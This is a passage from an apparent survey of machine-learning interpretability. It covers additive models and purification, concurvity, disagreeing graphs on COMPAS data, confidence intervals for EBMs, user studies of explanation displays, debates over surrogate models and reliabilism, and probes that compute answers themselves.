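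With unequal weights, fixing the columns can disturb the rows, so the algorithm may need several passes. Lengerich and colleagues prove that it converges quickly. Choosing the weights is harder, because the right ones come from the true distribution of cases. Researchers can only estimate that distribution, and some combinations of values may have few or no cases. Lengerich and colleagues tried three estimates on real data and found that the choice could change the curves considerably.

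Purification matters most for models whose training doesn't favour curves over heat maps. In one such model of California house prices, the raw heat map of latitude and longitude showed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification fixed this by moving the general effects of the latitudes and longitudes of Los Angeles and San Francisco into the curves. EBMs need less correction because they fit the curves first. Even so, in an EBM that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification clearly changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a blood test result involved in many interactions.

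The same ambiguity can mislead researchers who design experiments. Lengerich and colleagues re-examined a 2016 study by Wright, Ziegler and König, who simulated genetic data to test whether random forests can learn interactions. In their "interaction only" data, the outcome was the product of two gene variants, which apparently had no separate effects. In their "synergistic" data, each variant also had a separate effect of 1. After purification with equal weights, the separate effects are 0.5 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, while the interactions are equally strong. Lengerich and colleagues conclude that, among equally strong interactions, random forests more readily find those whose variables also have strong separate effects. The original results had suggested that random forests are poor at learning interactions.

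Other tools that model interactions as well as separate effects, such as sparse autoencoders with a component for combinations of features, also need this kind of rule.

### Correlated variables

Purification divides an effect between a curve and a heat map. When variables are related, we must also choose how to divide the effect between two curves. In the three-case example from Peru and Fiji, either the country's function or the number's function could account for the outcomes. Statisticians call this problem *concurvity*.

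Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity as the existence of functions g₁ to gₚ and a constant c, not all zero, such that

c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₚ(xₚ) = 0

for every case in the data. Anyone can add these functions to the model's curves, in any multiple, without changing a single prediction on those cases. Predictions would change only for new cases that break the relationship, and the data contain no examples of those.

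In one test by Siems and colleagues, x₁ is a random number that is equally likely to be positive or negative, x₂ is its absolute value, and the outcome equals x₂. The obvious model has a straight line for x₂ and a flat line for x₁. A V-shaped curve for x₁ and a flat line for x₂ would fit just as well. So would 100 times the V plus a line of slope −99 for x₂, but a reader of those graphs would think both variables had enormous effects. The ordinary correlation between x₁ and x₂ is zero, so a table of correlations would not reveal the problem. When Siems and colleagues trained a neural additive model on these data, it used both variables, and the two variables' contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

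Curves that cancel each other also occur in forecasting. NeuralProphet, a program that predicts time series, adds up a daily pattern and a weekly pattern, each built from waves. By default, the fastest of the three weekly waves repeats three times a week and the slowest daily wave repeats seven times, so the two patterns share no frequencies. This keeps the graphs clean but fits some data badly. Using 400 waves in each pattern improves the fit, but the patterns then share many frequencies. When Siems and colleagues tested this, the daily and weekly graphs filled with rapid oscillations that cancelled out in the sum.

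They remedy this by adding a penalty to the training objective. The penalty is the average size of the correlation between the contributions of each pair of variables, multiplied by a number that sets the penalty's strength. In the time-series example, it separated the daily and weekly patterns with a comparable fit. In the example with x₁ and its absolute value, it reduced the correlation between contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, with little loss of accuracy.

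The penalty makes the graphs easier to read, but it can't add information that the data lack. Siems and colleagues also tested two identical variables, of which only the first had generated the outcome. The model used both without the penalty but only one with it, and which one depended on the random starting point of training. When the variables had a correlation of 0.9 instead of 1, the model used the correct one more often. An EBM tends to spread a shared effect over all the variables because its training rotates through them slowly. Either approach can be reasonable, but a reader who doesn't know which one produced a flat curve can't tell whether the variable is irrelevant or its effect has been attributed to another variable.

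### Equally accurate models that disagree

Chang and colleagues compared nine ways to fit a GAM on ten real datasets, mostly from medicine but also from finance, retail and criminal justice. The datasets had 457 to 284,807 cases and 6 to 57 variables. The average AUC was 86.6% for both EBMs and XGBoost restricted to one variable per tree, 86.5% for splines, and 86.4% for the fused lasso, which favours flat stretches by penalising every jump. XGBoost with three-level trees, which can combine variables, also reached 86.6%. There was therefore almost no reason to prefer one of the four GAM methods for its accuracy.

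The models' graphs could still contradict each other. One dataset covered 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS software had scored for their risk of reoffending. Race had a strong effect on predicted reoffending in a spline model, but almost none in a version of the EBM that used only greedy steps, with no rotation through the variables. Their AUCs were 74.3% and 74.5%, a smaller difference than the variation of about 1.5 points between random splits of the data. In the spline model, predicted risk also rose steeply with the length of a defendant's stay, while the fused lasso's graph of the same variable was flat.

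A model can treat racial groups differently even when its graph for race is flat, because greedy training puts most of the weight on a few strong variables, and these may correlate with race. The ordinary EBM showed much larger effects of race and sex. Chang and colleagues therefore recommend models that use many variables for detecting bias, although they acknowledge that there is no easy way to judge which graph is closer to the causal truth.

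Using few variables can also make predictions worse for small groups. On the COMPAS data, the average prediction error (log loss) was 0.586 for the ordinary EBM and 0.589 for the greedy one, a difference of about 0.5%. The greedy model's loss was 6.5% higher for the 31 Asian defendants but 2.3% lower for the 11 Native American defendants. With such small groups and mixed results, this is thin evidence by itself. The results on census data are more convincing. When Chang and colleagues removed race from an EBM that predicted income, the loss rose by 0.15% overall and 0.02% for white people, but by 5.6% for a group of 311 Native Americans. An analyst who looked only at overall accuracy would hardly notice that race mattered.

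Current EBM software combines greedy steps with rotation, so its graphs presumably fall somewhere between these two versions.

Chang and colleagues also asked which methods reveal peculiarities in the data. EBMs and the fused lasso both showed the drop in risk at the filled-in oxygen value of 332, but splines blurred it. For systolic blood pressure, only the tree-based methods found dips in risk near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues think these are thresholds at which doctors begin more aggressive treatment, so patients just above a threshold do better than those just below.

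But trees can also produce false jumps. Chang and colleagues kept the real patient records but replaced the outcomes with ones generated by a known GAM, so they could compare each fitted curve with the true one. Most methods did best on outcomes generated by the same method. When splines generated the outcomes, the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, but the EBM's curve still dropped at 175 and jumped at 225. The dips in the curves fitted to the real outcomes are therefore weaker evidence of treatment thresholds than they seem.

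The fused lasso scored 54 out of 100 for how well it recovered the true curves in its worst case, compared with 52 for restricted XGBoost, 38 for EBMs and 35 for splines. Chang and colleagues still rank EBMs first overall, narrowly ahead of XGBoost, after counting accuracy and several other properties. Rich Caruana, one of those colleagues, helped develop EBMs. Many scientific papers draw conclusions from the curves of a single GAM, usually one fitted with splines, and Chang and colleagues ask how many of those conclusions would hold with a different method. A practical response is to fit the data in several ways and trust only the patterns that recur, though similar methods may produce the same error.

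### Better error bars

Graphs also differ because of chance. An EBM's error bars come from the spread between its training runs, and no theory guarantees that they have the right width. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed a replacement that estimates how much the curves would change if someone collected a new dataset and trained the model again.

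Ordinary boosting keeps adding trees, which makes its final state hard to analyse. Fang and colleagues average the trees instead. After round b, the new curve for a variable is

f_b = ((b − 1)/b) · f_{b−1} + (λ/b) · t_b

where t_b is the latest tree and λ the learning rate. Each new tree changes the average less than the one before, so the curve settles down. They prove that in the limit its height at any point x is a weighted sum of the outcomes in the training data. Statisticians know how random noise affects a weighted sum, and this gives a 95% confidence interval of

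f(x) ± 1.96 · σ · ‖r(x)‖

where σ is the estimated noise in the outcomes and ‖r(x)‖ is the length of the list of weights. Averaging also shrinks the curve, by half when λ is 1, so the basic method has to scale it back up. A second version avoids this by ignoring a variable's own earlier trees when it fits a new one, much as backfitting does.

In simulations with 1,000 cases, the 95% intervals from ordinary EBMs contained the true value only 29% of the time with five variables and 51% with twenty. Intervals from the second version of the new method contained it between 94.5% and 95.1% of the time. They were about five to seven times as wide, so the ordinary EBMs' intervals had greatly understated the uncertainty. The new method predicted less accurately in these simulations, with errors 29% larger for five variables and 72% larger for twenty. On three of four real datasets, its accuracy was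 close to that of ordinary EBMs.

With intervals like these, a researcher could judge whether a small jump in a curve is more than noise, but the intervals don't resolve the other problems. The proofs assume that the true relationship is additive, that its curves don't jump, and that the variables don't overlap too much. The basic method needs almost no concurvity unless it learns very slowly, while the second version needs a weaker condition. The method doesn't yet handle interactions or yes-or-no outcomes, and the pneumonia model has both.

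### What people get from the graphs

All of this assumes a reader who studies the graphs carefully and knows what they mean. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists read graphs this way. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into a task about predicting income from census data. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the people with high incomes with 38, the average, which created a spike in the graph for age.

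Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and a trained model. Six used the graphs of an EBM. The other five used a model that combines variables freely, along with SHAP, a post-hoc method that divides the credit for each prediction among the variables. The two models were about equally accurate. The researchers counted a problem as found if a participant expressed any confusion or suspicion about it, but participants still found only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Four participants noticed the false ages, and one noticed that three job categories were the same category under different names. Yet the participants rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7. One who saw the spike at 38 commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

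Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people who had experience with machine learning. Those who saw EBM graphs answered more factual questions about the displays correctly than those who saw SHAP displays, and found the task less demanding. But when asked what the axes meant, only 1.9% of the participants could accurately describe the score axis of the graphs for single variables. Another 7.5% were partly right, 43% repeated the axis title, and almost half got it wrong, often because they mistook the score for the prediction. Readers need to understand this axis to work out a prediction from an EBM's graphs.

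The researchers showed about half of the survey participants displays with the variable names rearranged, so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it. The drop in confidence was larger with EBMs than with SHAP. People with more experience of machine learning read the displays more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

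In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) added a group without such displays. They randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups and asked them five multiple-choice questions about a model of the same census data. The control group got a standard XGBoost model and had to write or find code for any graphs they wanted. One group got ready-made displays from an EBM, and another got them from SHAP. The last two groups got interactive programs from Microsoft and Google that let them change inputs and compare cases.

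| Group | Correct answers | Time (minutes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No ready-made displays | 59.2% | 19.7 |
| EBM graphs | 44.2% | 3.9 |
| SHAP displays | 42.4% | 4.6 |
| Interactive program based on an EBM | 40.9% | 3.3 |
| Interactive program based on SHAP | 41.7% | 4.6 |

Kaur and colleagues attribute the result to *satisficing*, the habit of accepting the first answer that seems good enough. The interactive programs were meant to encourage deeper thought, but people found them harder to use and did no better with them.

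The experiment shows that ready-made graphs don't guarantee understanding, but it is weaker evidence that they impair it. Some of the wrong answers were designed to match what a quick look at the displays would suggest, which put the people who were given displays at a disadvantage. The control group could also click on hints that contained code or a finished display. And since its members worked about five times as long on average, the experiment can't separate the effect of the graphs from the effect of effort. A fairer test would hold the time constant.

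In an experiment that both of these papers summarise, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues varied the number of input variables in a model and whether people could see inside it. People found it easier to work out what the model would predict when it had few variables. Neither change affected how willing they were to follow its predictions, but people who could see too much of its workings were more likely to follow it when it made a mistake. Kaur and colleagues (2020) attribute this to information overload. If they are right, even a completely faithful display can distract its readers from an error.

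## The dispute over explaining one model with another

An EBM makes its own predictions, so reading its graphs means reading the model itself. Many organisations instead use a black box and add a second model to explain it. A second model that imitates the black box's outputs, and that people read in its place, is called a *surrogate model*. Researchers disagree about how much people can learn from a surrogate, and several of their arguments apply to any interpretability tool that is itself a fitted model.

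### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known case against surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should use inherently interpretable models from the start. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour.

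Her first premise is that such an explanation must be wrong somewhere if the black box is too complicated to read. A readable explanation that matched the black box on every input would be the same function, so the black box would have been interpretable all along and the explanation could replace it.

This argument is sound for surrogates, and it fits EBMs, whose tables replace the trees entirely. But some explanations aren't meant to imitate the whole model. The statement that a loan application would have succeeded with $1,000 less debt covers a single case, and it can be exactly true. Rudin still objects to such statements, because the smallest change that reverses a decision may differ from person to person, and because knowing it doesn't help a decision-maker who has to weigh facts the model never received.

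An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin argues that people who can't tell which explanations are wrong can't trust any of them. Someone with access to the black box can check whether the two outputs agree in a given case, but the two can still reach the same output for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history, without using race, but both factors correlate with race in the data. A surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well from race, and a judge would then read, wrongly, that the model predicts a defendant will be arrested because he is black.

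Rudin thinks something like this happened in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS, the risk score from the Broward County data, of racial bias. ProPublica had fitted a linear model to the scores, which depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. However, COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model would miss some of the effect of age and could attribute it to race. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

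She also points out that a surrogate gives people two models to troubleshoot. People already have to type more than 130 inputs into COMPAS. If each input has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

Her second premise is that giving up the black box often costs nothing. On structured data with meaningful variables, she writes, complex models often do no better than much simpler ones after careful preparation of the data. One of her examples is a list of three rules that an algorithm called CORELS found in the Broward County data. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Its error rates are similar to those of COMPAS. (COMPAS is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin notes that, going by its documentation, people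 could read it if the company published it, so the example shows little about models that are too complicated to read.)

Rudin uses the two premises to derive a possible rule for high-stakes decisions, under which nobody could deploy a black box if an interpretable model performed equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

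### Are readable models as accurate?

The second premise is an empirical claim, and several large comparisons now provide evidence on it. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets. Five of the alternatives were black boxes: random forests, XGBoost, CatBoost (which is similar to XGBoost), and two kinds of neural network. They tuned every method extensively, using 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data.

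Twenty datasets is a small sample. *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) used 216 and found that EBMs consistently predicted numerical outcomes well, but it compared interpretable methods only with each other. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski et al., 2026) included black boxes in its comparison. On TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets, a new additive model with pairwise terms ranked in the top third of about 30 methods.

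They also tested how well the model predicts unfamiliar cases. For 40 datasets with numerical outcomes, they used a search procedure to remove a connected region from the middle of the data, chosen to make prediction there difficult. They trained the models on the rest and tested them on the missing region. The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, and the difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). Ordinary benchmarks miss this advantage, which matters because hospitals and lenders regularly meet cases unlike those in their records. However, the test assumes that the relationship between inputs and outcome stays the same in the new region, and it compared the additive model only with LightGBM.

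Black boxes have improved since Rudin compared simple models with boosted trees, random forests and the deep networks of 2018. The strongest methods are now *tabular foundation models*, neural networks trained in advance on many tables that then make predictions for a new table without the usual fitting. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the company's own tabular foundation model, which has 220 million parameters. On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets, the model has an Elo rating of 1866, compared with 1404 for LightGBM after tuning and averaging many versions. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model rated 400 points higher should win about 91% of comparisons. For a gap of 462 points, the figure is about 93%.

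Elo ratings measure how often a model wins, but not by how much. Prior Labs also reports the average gain from replacing each method with the best one for each dataset, which is 7.0% for TabPFN-3.5 and 16.4% for LightGBM. This measure can still exaggerate differences between methods. On two datasets, one about contaminated hazelnut spread and one about Polish bankruptcies, the best methods have an AUC above 0.997, so a tiny absolute difference looks like a large relative one.

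Erickson and colleagues included EBMs when they launched TabArena, but Prior Labs' TabArena tables omit them and so don't show how far behind EBMs are. Kruschel and colleagues' conclusion may still hold against the black boxes they tested, but extending it to the best black boxes of 2026 without a new comparison would be a mistake.

Rudin also argues that readable models help researchers find problems in their data, which no benchmark of this kind can test because it fixes the data in advance. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. It improved much more when the researchers read the models, noticed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and started again. The pneumonia model's heart-rate graph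 led to a similar discovery, that hospitals had entered 0 for most patients.

All of these comparisons involve predicting one column of a table from the others, and the columns already mean something to people, so the results don't show that a readable model could replace a language model. A language model has to continue a sequence of words. No additive model or rule list comes close to doing that, so Rudin's rule would permit the language model. Her first premise still applies, since any readable surrogate for a language model would be wrong somewhere, but nobody can avoid that problem by choosing a readable model instead.

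### Several meanings of "interpretable"

The additive model that did well on TALENT contains a term for every pair of variables, each shown as a heat map, so a table with many columns produces far more heat maps than anyone could read. Dimitriadis and colleagues found that a version with only single-variable curves did worse. The full model's ranking is therefore evidence that additive models are accurate, but not that they are accurate when simple enough for people to read.

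Zachary Lipton's 2016 paper *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* draws distinctions that help clarify this dispute. A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has a meaning that people can grasp. A training algorithm is *transparent* if people understand how it behaves, for example whether it always arrives at the same solution. Lipton puts post-hoc explanations, such as text, pictures and examples the model treats as similar, in a separate category because they can be informative without showing how the model works.

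A model can have one of these properties without the others. The three CORELS rules are simulatable. An EBM with 1,000 heat maps is decomposable, since each heat map has a definite meaning, but nobody could work through it from memory. A linear model with thousands of obscure variables is neither simulatable nor decomposable, although its training is well understood. Lipton concluded that a model isn't automatically interpretable because it is linear or a decision tree, and that a small neural network can be easier to follow than a huge tree.

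Rudin accepts that no single definition of interpretability can fit every field. But her rule compares black boxes with "interpretable" models, and the result may depend on which property a regulator asks for. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) criticise the habit of declaring a whole class of models interpretable and then only trying to make its members more accurate. They ask whether all the models in such a class are equally interpretable, and GAMs with pairwise terms clearly are not.

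### Auditing a risk score with a surrogate

Rudin's rule is addressed to whoever chooses the model. An outside auditor has no such choice and often can't even run the model on new cases. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, developed a method for this situation. The auditor needs a set of past cases that includes the black box's score for each person, what later happened to that person, and at least some of the input variables. The method then has five steps:

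1. Check whether the score has a straight-line relationship with the log-odds of the outcome. If it doesn't, stretch or compress the scale until it does.
2. Train an additive model to predict the score. This is the surrogate, which Tan and colleagues call the mimic model.
3. Train a second additive model, with the same variables and the same cases, to predict the actual outcome.
4. Subtract each curve of the second model from the matching curve of the first, and calculate error bars for the difference.
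5. Test whether the data lack an important variable that the black box used.

The comparison in step 4 distinguishes the method from an ordinary surrogate. A surrogate alone might show that a score rises with the number of prior arrests, which is unremarkable if the real risk also rises. The difference between the curve for the score and the curve for the real risk shows where the score departs from that risk. Additive models suit this purpose because an auditor can subtract one from another, curve by curve, while there is no obvious way to do this with random forests.

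Tan and colleagues first tried the method on two scores whose inputs they knew. One was a simple formula for the chance that a person stopped by the New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. The surrogate, fitted to 126,457 cases with 40 variables, recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other variables zero weight. The other score was a Chicago police rating of a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. The police had released 16 variables and stated that the score used only eight of them. The surrogate's curves for the remaining eight, including race and sex, were flat. The model of actual outcomes did use the remaining eight, so they contained information that the score did not use.

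The method also produced a plausible finding about Lending Club, a company that rated loans between individuals. In the model of actual defaults, having a mortgage raised the risk much more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the housing crisis, than for later ones. The surrogate showed the same pattern, but it was much weaker. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company updated its ratings cautiously and lagged behind events.

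They then turned to COMPAS, using ProPublica's data. The curves for the number of prior offences agreed closely, but those for race differed. COMPAS gave African Americans higher scores, and white people lower ones, than the recorded outcomes would justify. It also seemed to overestimate the risk for women and underestimate it for men. It gave low scores to people aged 18 and 19, although their actual risk appeared to be the highest. Some of these groups are small, with people between 18 and 20 making up only 3% of the data and women 19%. The outcomes are also imperfect because they record arrests, which past discrimination may have affected.

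### What the fit error does to the audit

The surrogates fit some scores better than others. The table gives their typical error (the root mean squared error), in points on each score's own scale.

| Score | Scale | Linear model | Additive model | Additive model with pairs | Random forest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York weapons | 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Chicago shootings | 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
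| Lending Club | 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| COMPAS | 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |

An error of two points is about 22% of the range of COMPAS scores. The additive model with pairs had an error of about 7% of the range for Lending Club and 3% for Chicago. The surrogate would poorly explain why COMPAS gave a particular defendant a 7, since it could easily predict a 5 or a 9.

The curves could still be accurate even though individual predictions weren't, because if the errors were random, they would largely cancel out over thousands of people. So it matters where the errors come from. The random forest, a more flexible surrogate, did no better than the additive model. More data barely helped. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on only 1,000 people raised it to 2.1. Tan and colleagues conclude that ProPublica's data probably lack something that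 COMPAS uses.

Their test in step 5 supports this. If a missing variable affects both the score and the real outcome, the surrogate and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two sets of errors was small but clearly above zero for COMPAS (between 0.10 and 0.13), and zero or close to zero for the other three scores.

A missing variable causes errors that don't cancel out. Suppose a score never uses race but adds two points for people without a steady job, and the auditor has no data on jobs. If 60% of one racial group and 40% of another lack a steady job, the surrogate will show a racial difference of 0.4 points. Suppose also that lacking a steady job does raise the risk, but only by the equivalent of one point. The outcome model will then show a racial difference of 0.2, and subtracting the curves leaves 0.2. The auditor would be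 right that the score treats the first group more harshly than the outcomes justify. But the excess comes from giving too much weight to jobs, and an auditor who concluded that the score uses race would be making the mistake Rudin attributes to ProPublica.

Tan and colleagues know that the race curve can't separate these possibilities. They include race in the surrogate to reveal bias that enters through other variables. They list several explanations for each difference they found and say that further tests are needed to decide between them. The curves for prior offences need similar caution. Tan and colleagues take the close agreement there as a sign that the surrogate is faithful, but Rudin, citing another analysis, writes that COMPAS doesn't seem to depend heavily on criminal history. The surrogate may have used prior offences as a substitute for a variable it wasn't given.

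The audit is most useful for finding questions, because an auditor doesn't need to decide in advance which variables to investigate. Nobody had told the researchers to look at teenagers or at mortgages from 2007. The audit's conclusions about how the score works are much weaker when the surrogate fits badly, and even a good fit doesn't guarantee that they're right. Some explainers sample a model's outputs on artificial inputs, and a developer can build a discriminatory model that appears harmless in their explanations.

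### The regress argument

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, agree with Rudin that adding an explainer doesn't solve the problem, but unlike her, they defend black boxes in medicine. They imagine an algorithm A that classifies skin lesions and an *interpretable predictor* P, a separate program meant to reveal how A works. P might report that the size, shape and colour of a mole led A to diagnose melanoma. A physician who relies on this report needs a reason to believe that it describes A. But the physician has only an appealing picture, such as a heat map or a decision tree, and P may have ignored important variables. To justify trusting P, someone would have to make P transparent, perhaps with a third program, which would raise the same question again.

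Durán and Jongsma's argument is strongest when P is a black box. If P is a short additive model, people can read all of it, and the regress stops there. They still need to know whether P matches A, but they can measure that without a third model. Tan and colleagues did so and found a good match for one score and a poor one for another. A surrogate that matches the outputs could still reach them differently, as Rudin points out. The argument also has little force against inherently interpretable models, because they involve no separate P. Durán and Jongsma mainly object that insisting on such models might defeat the purpose of using AI in medicine. That worry depends on the accuracy question.

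Their alternative is *computational reliabilism*. People are justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They don't need to know how it works. If a program that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, medical staff are justified in believing that its next dose is right. Durán and Jongsma take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

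- Developers have compared the results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- The results don't depend on arbitrary features of the model.
- The method has a history of successful use.
- Experts have examined and approved it.

They acknowledge that reliability can vary from place to place, so a system that works at a New York cancer centre may do worse at a hospital in Copenhagen. They also acknowledge that a justified belief doesn't settle what to do. If a reliable algorithm predicts that a premature baby will develop a dangerous infection, one physician may give antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both can accept the prediction and claim to put safety first.

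### Objections and replies

The journal published several commentaries on the article. Some commentators doubted that reliability can replace transparency as a basis for trust. Thomas Grote suggested that algorithms should also report how uncertain they are, though this wouldn't be enough by itself. Durán and Jongsma replied in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that their list of signs was never meant to be complete. They said that uncertainty estimates could be added and that people could rank some signs above others, so that trust comes in degrees. They also agreed with a commentator that it is excessive to expect physicians to become programmers, though physicians should be able to judge the quality of the input data and whether a result is reasonable.

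Another objection is that beliefs and actions aren't always as separate in medicine as Durán and Jongsma suppose. The pneumonia rule about asthma would have passed a test against hospital records because it was reliable for patients who received the usual care, but hospitals wanted to use it to decide who should receive that care. Experts noticed the danger because they could read the rule. The reliabilist can answer that expert approval is one of the four signs, but experts who see only a list of predictions have much less evidence to judge by.

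Durán and Jongsma partly concede this. They present reliabilism as needing no transparency, but later in the same article they recommend transparency as a further sign of reliability and call it necessary but not sufficient. In their reply to the commentators, they again describe reliabilism as an alternative to transparency. The most defensible reading is probably that an explanation is one piece of evidence among others.

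In *Beyond transparency* (2025), Durán extends the theory to machine learning and groups the signs of reliability into three types: the technical performance of the algorithm, good scientific practice, and the social processes by which researchers accept or reject results. He uses a notorious 2016 study to show why technical performance isn't enough. Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from other people, which it did with about 95% accuracy. To check whether it had simply memorised the photographs, they retrained it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. Durán argues that although the network succeeded by ordinary technical standards, it gave nobody a reason to believe that a person is a criminal, because facial features alone can't justify that belief. He compares the network to Ptolemy's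 model of the planets, which made good predictions from a false account of how planets move.

This makes reliabilism more demanding and more plausible, but also harder to apply. The face classifier fails because we already know enough about crime and faces to reject it. Researchers may have no such background knowledge for judging a new medical pattern or a claim about what happens inside a neural network, so they will have to rely more on technical tests. Durán also acknowledges in a footnote that a defender of explanation tools could reply that such a tool might have shown that the network was ignoring everything scientifically relevant in the photographs.

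### Useful falsehoods

The philosopher Will Fleisher challenges the assumption that an explanation has to be completely true. In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022), he compares surrogates with idealised models in science. The ideal gas law falsely treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, yet it helps people understand why a gas in a smaller container has a higher pressure. By the same reasoning, a surrogate can give people some real understanding of the black box even though it works differently. Fleisher can therefore accept Rudin's premise that surrogates are wrong somewhere and still reject her conclusion.

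The comparison also suggests that people using a surrogate need to know where it fails, by how much, and what it leaves out. Physicists know that the gas law fails at high pressures and low temperatures, and roughly by how much. They also know that it leaves out the attraction between molecules and that this hardly matters in ordinary air. The surrogate for Chicago's shooting score comes close to this standard, since its error is small and the police had stated which variables the score used. For COMPAS, nobody knows which variable is missing or, therefore, for which defendants the surrogate is misleading.

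### Giving reasons for a refused loan

In lending, these questions have legal consequences. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) notes that financial regulators require lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. A lender that uses logistic regression can take the reasons from the model. A lender that uses XGBoost has to get them from a separate tool, and if that tool is wrong, the applicant gets false reasons and may spend months fixing the wrong problem. Rudin found it unclear whether European data protection law required explanations of automated decisions to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

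One way to close the gap, drawn from bank supervision, is to treat the explanation tool as a model that needs its own tests. In 2011 guidance, the US Federal Reserve and Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to validate their models, which they defined broadly as quantitative methods that turn input data into quantitative estimates. The guidance predates most of today's explanation tools, but a program that turns a loan application into a list of numerical contributions fits the definition. A bank could test such a program by changing the factors it lists and rerunning the credit model. If a refusal letter gives high debt as the main reason, lowering the debt in the application should improve the score more than changing factors further down the list.

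## Probes: when the tool learns the task itself

A surrogate imitates the target model's outputs but may reach them by different steps. A probe is also a trained model, so it can compute an answer that the target model never computed. This can happen even though a probe takes the target model's activations as input, which seems to offer a more direct view of the target model's steps.

To train a probe, researchers run labelled texts through the target model and save the activations at one layer. Without changing the target model's weights, they train a small classifier to predict each label from the saved activation, then measure its accuracy on new texts. The labels might be parts of speech. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "we love films", so a probe that receives only the activation for "love" can tell the two apart only if that activation contains some information about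 the neighbouring words.

A linear probe predicts that a property is present if a weighted sum of the neurons' values is above some threshold. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) probe first passes the activation through one or more hidden layers of its own. With either kind, accuracy well above chance shows that the activation contains information about the property, because the activation is the probe's only input. It doesn't show that the network computed the property itself or that it uses the result, though people often conclude both.

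### A probe that computes its own answer

Suppose an activation stores two bits separately. The bit a is 1 if a text is in French, and b is 1 if it is a question. A researcher trains a probe to predict whether a differs from b, a function known as XOR ("exclusive or"). A linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right. The rule a + b > 0.5, for instance, fails only for French questions. No linear rule gets all four, for the same reason that no linear function can tell whether two numbers have the same sign. An MLP probe with two hidden neurons can do it by computing ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1):

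| a | b | ReLU(a + b) | ReLU(a + b − 1) | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The probe makes the comparison itself, so its perfect score doesn't show that the network ever did.

Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran a version of this test without any network. They hid two random bits in lists of 64 numbers and trained probes to predict whether the bits matched. A quadratic probe, which can multiply the numbers in the list by one another, was right every time, while a linear probe scored 50.1%. (The usual training methods minimise an average penalty instead of counting errors. When all four cases are equally common, that penalty is lowest with every weight at zero, so a linear probe ends up guessing.)

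They also tested whether probes could tell if a subject and a verb agree in number, using activations from three small language models. Each pair combined a subject from one sentence with a verb from another, so only the probe could have compared them. On the largest model, a probe that computed a linear function of simpler probes' scores had an AUC of 0.755, while one that could multiply two weighted sums of those scores reached 0.955.

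### Control tasks

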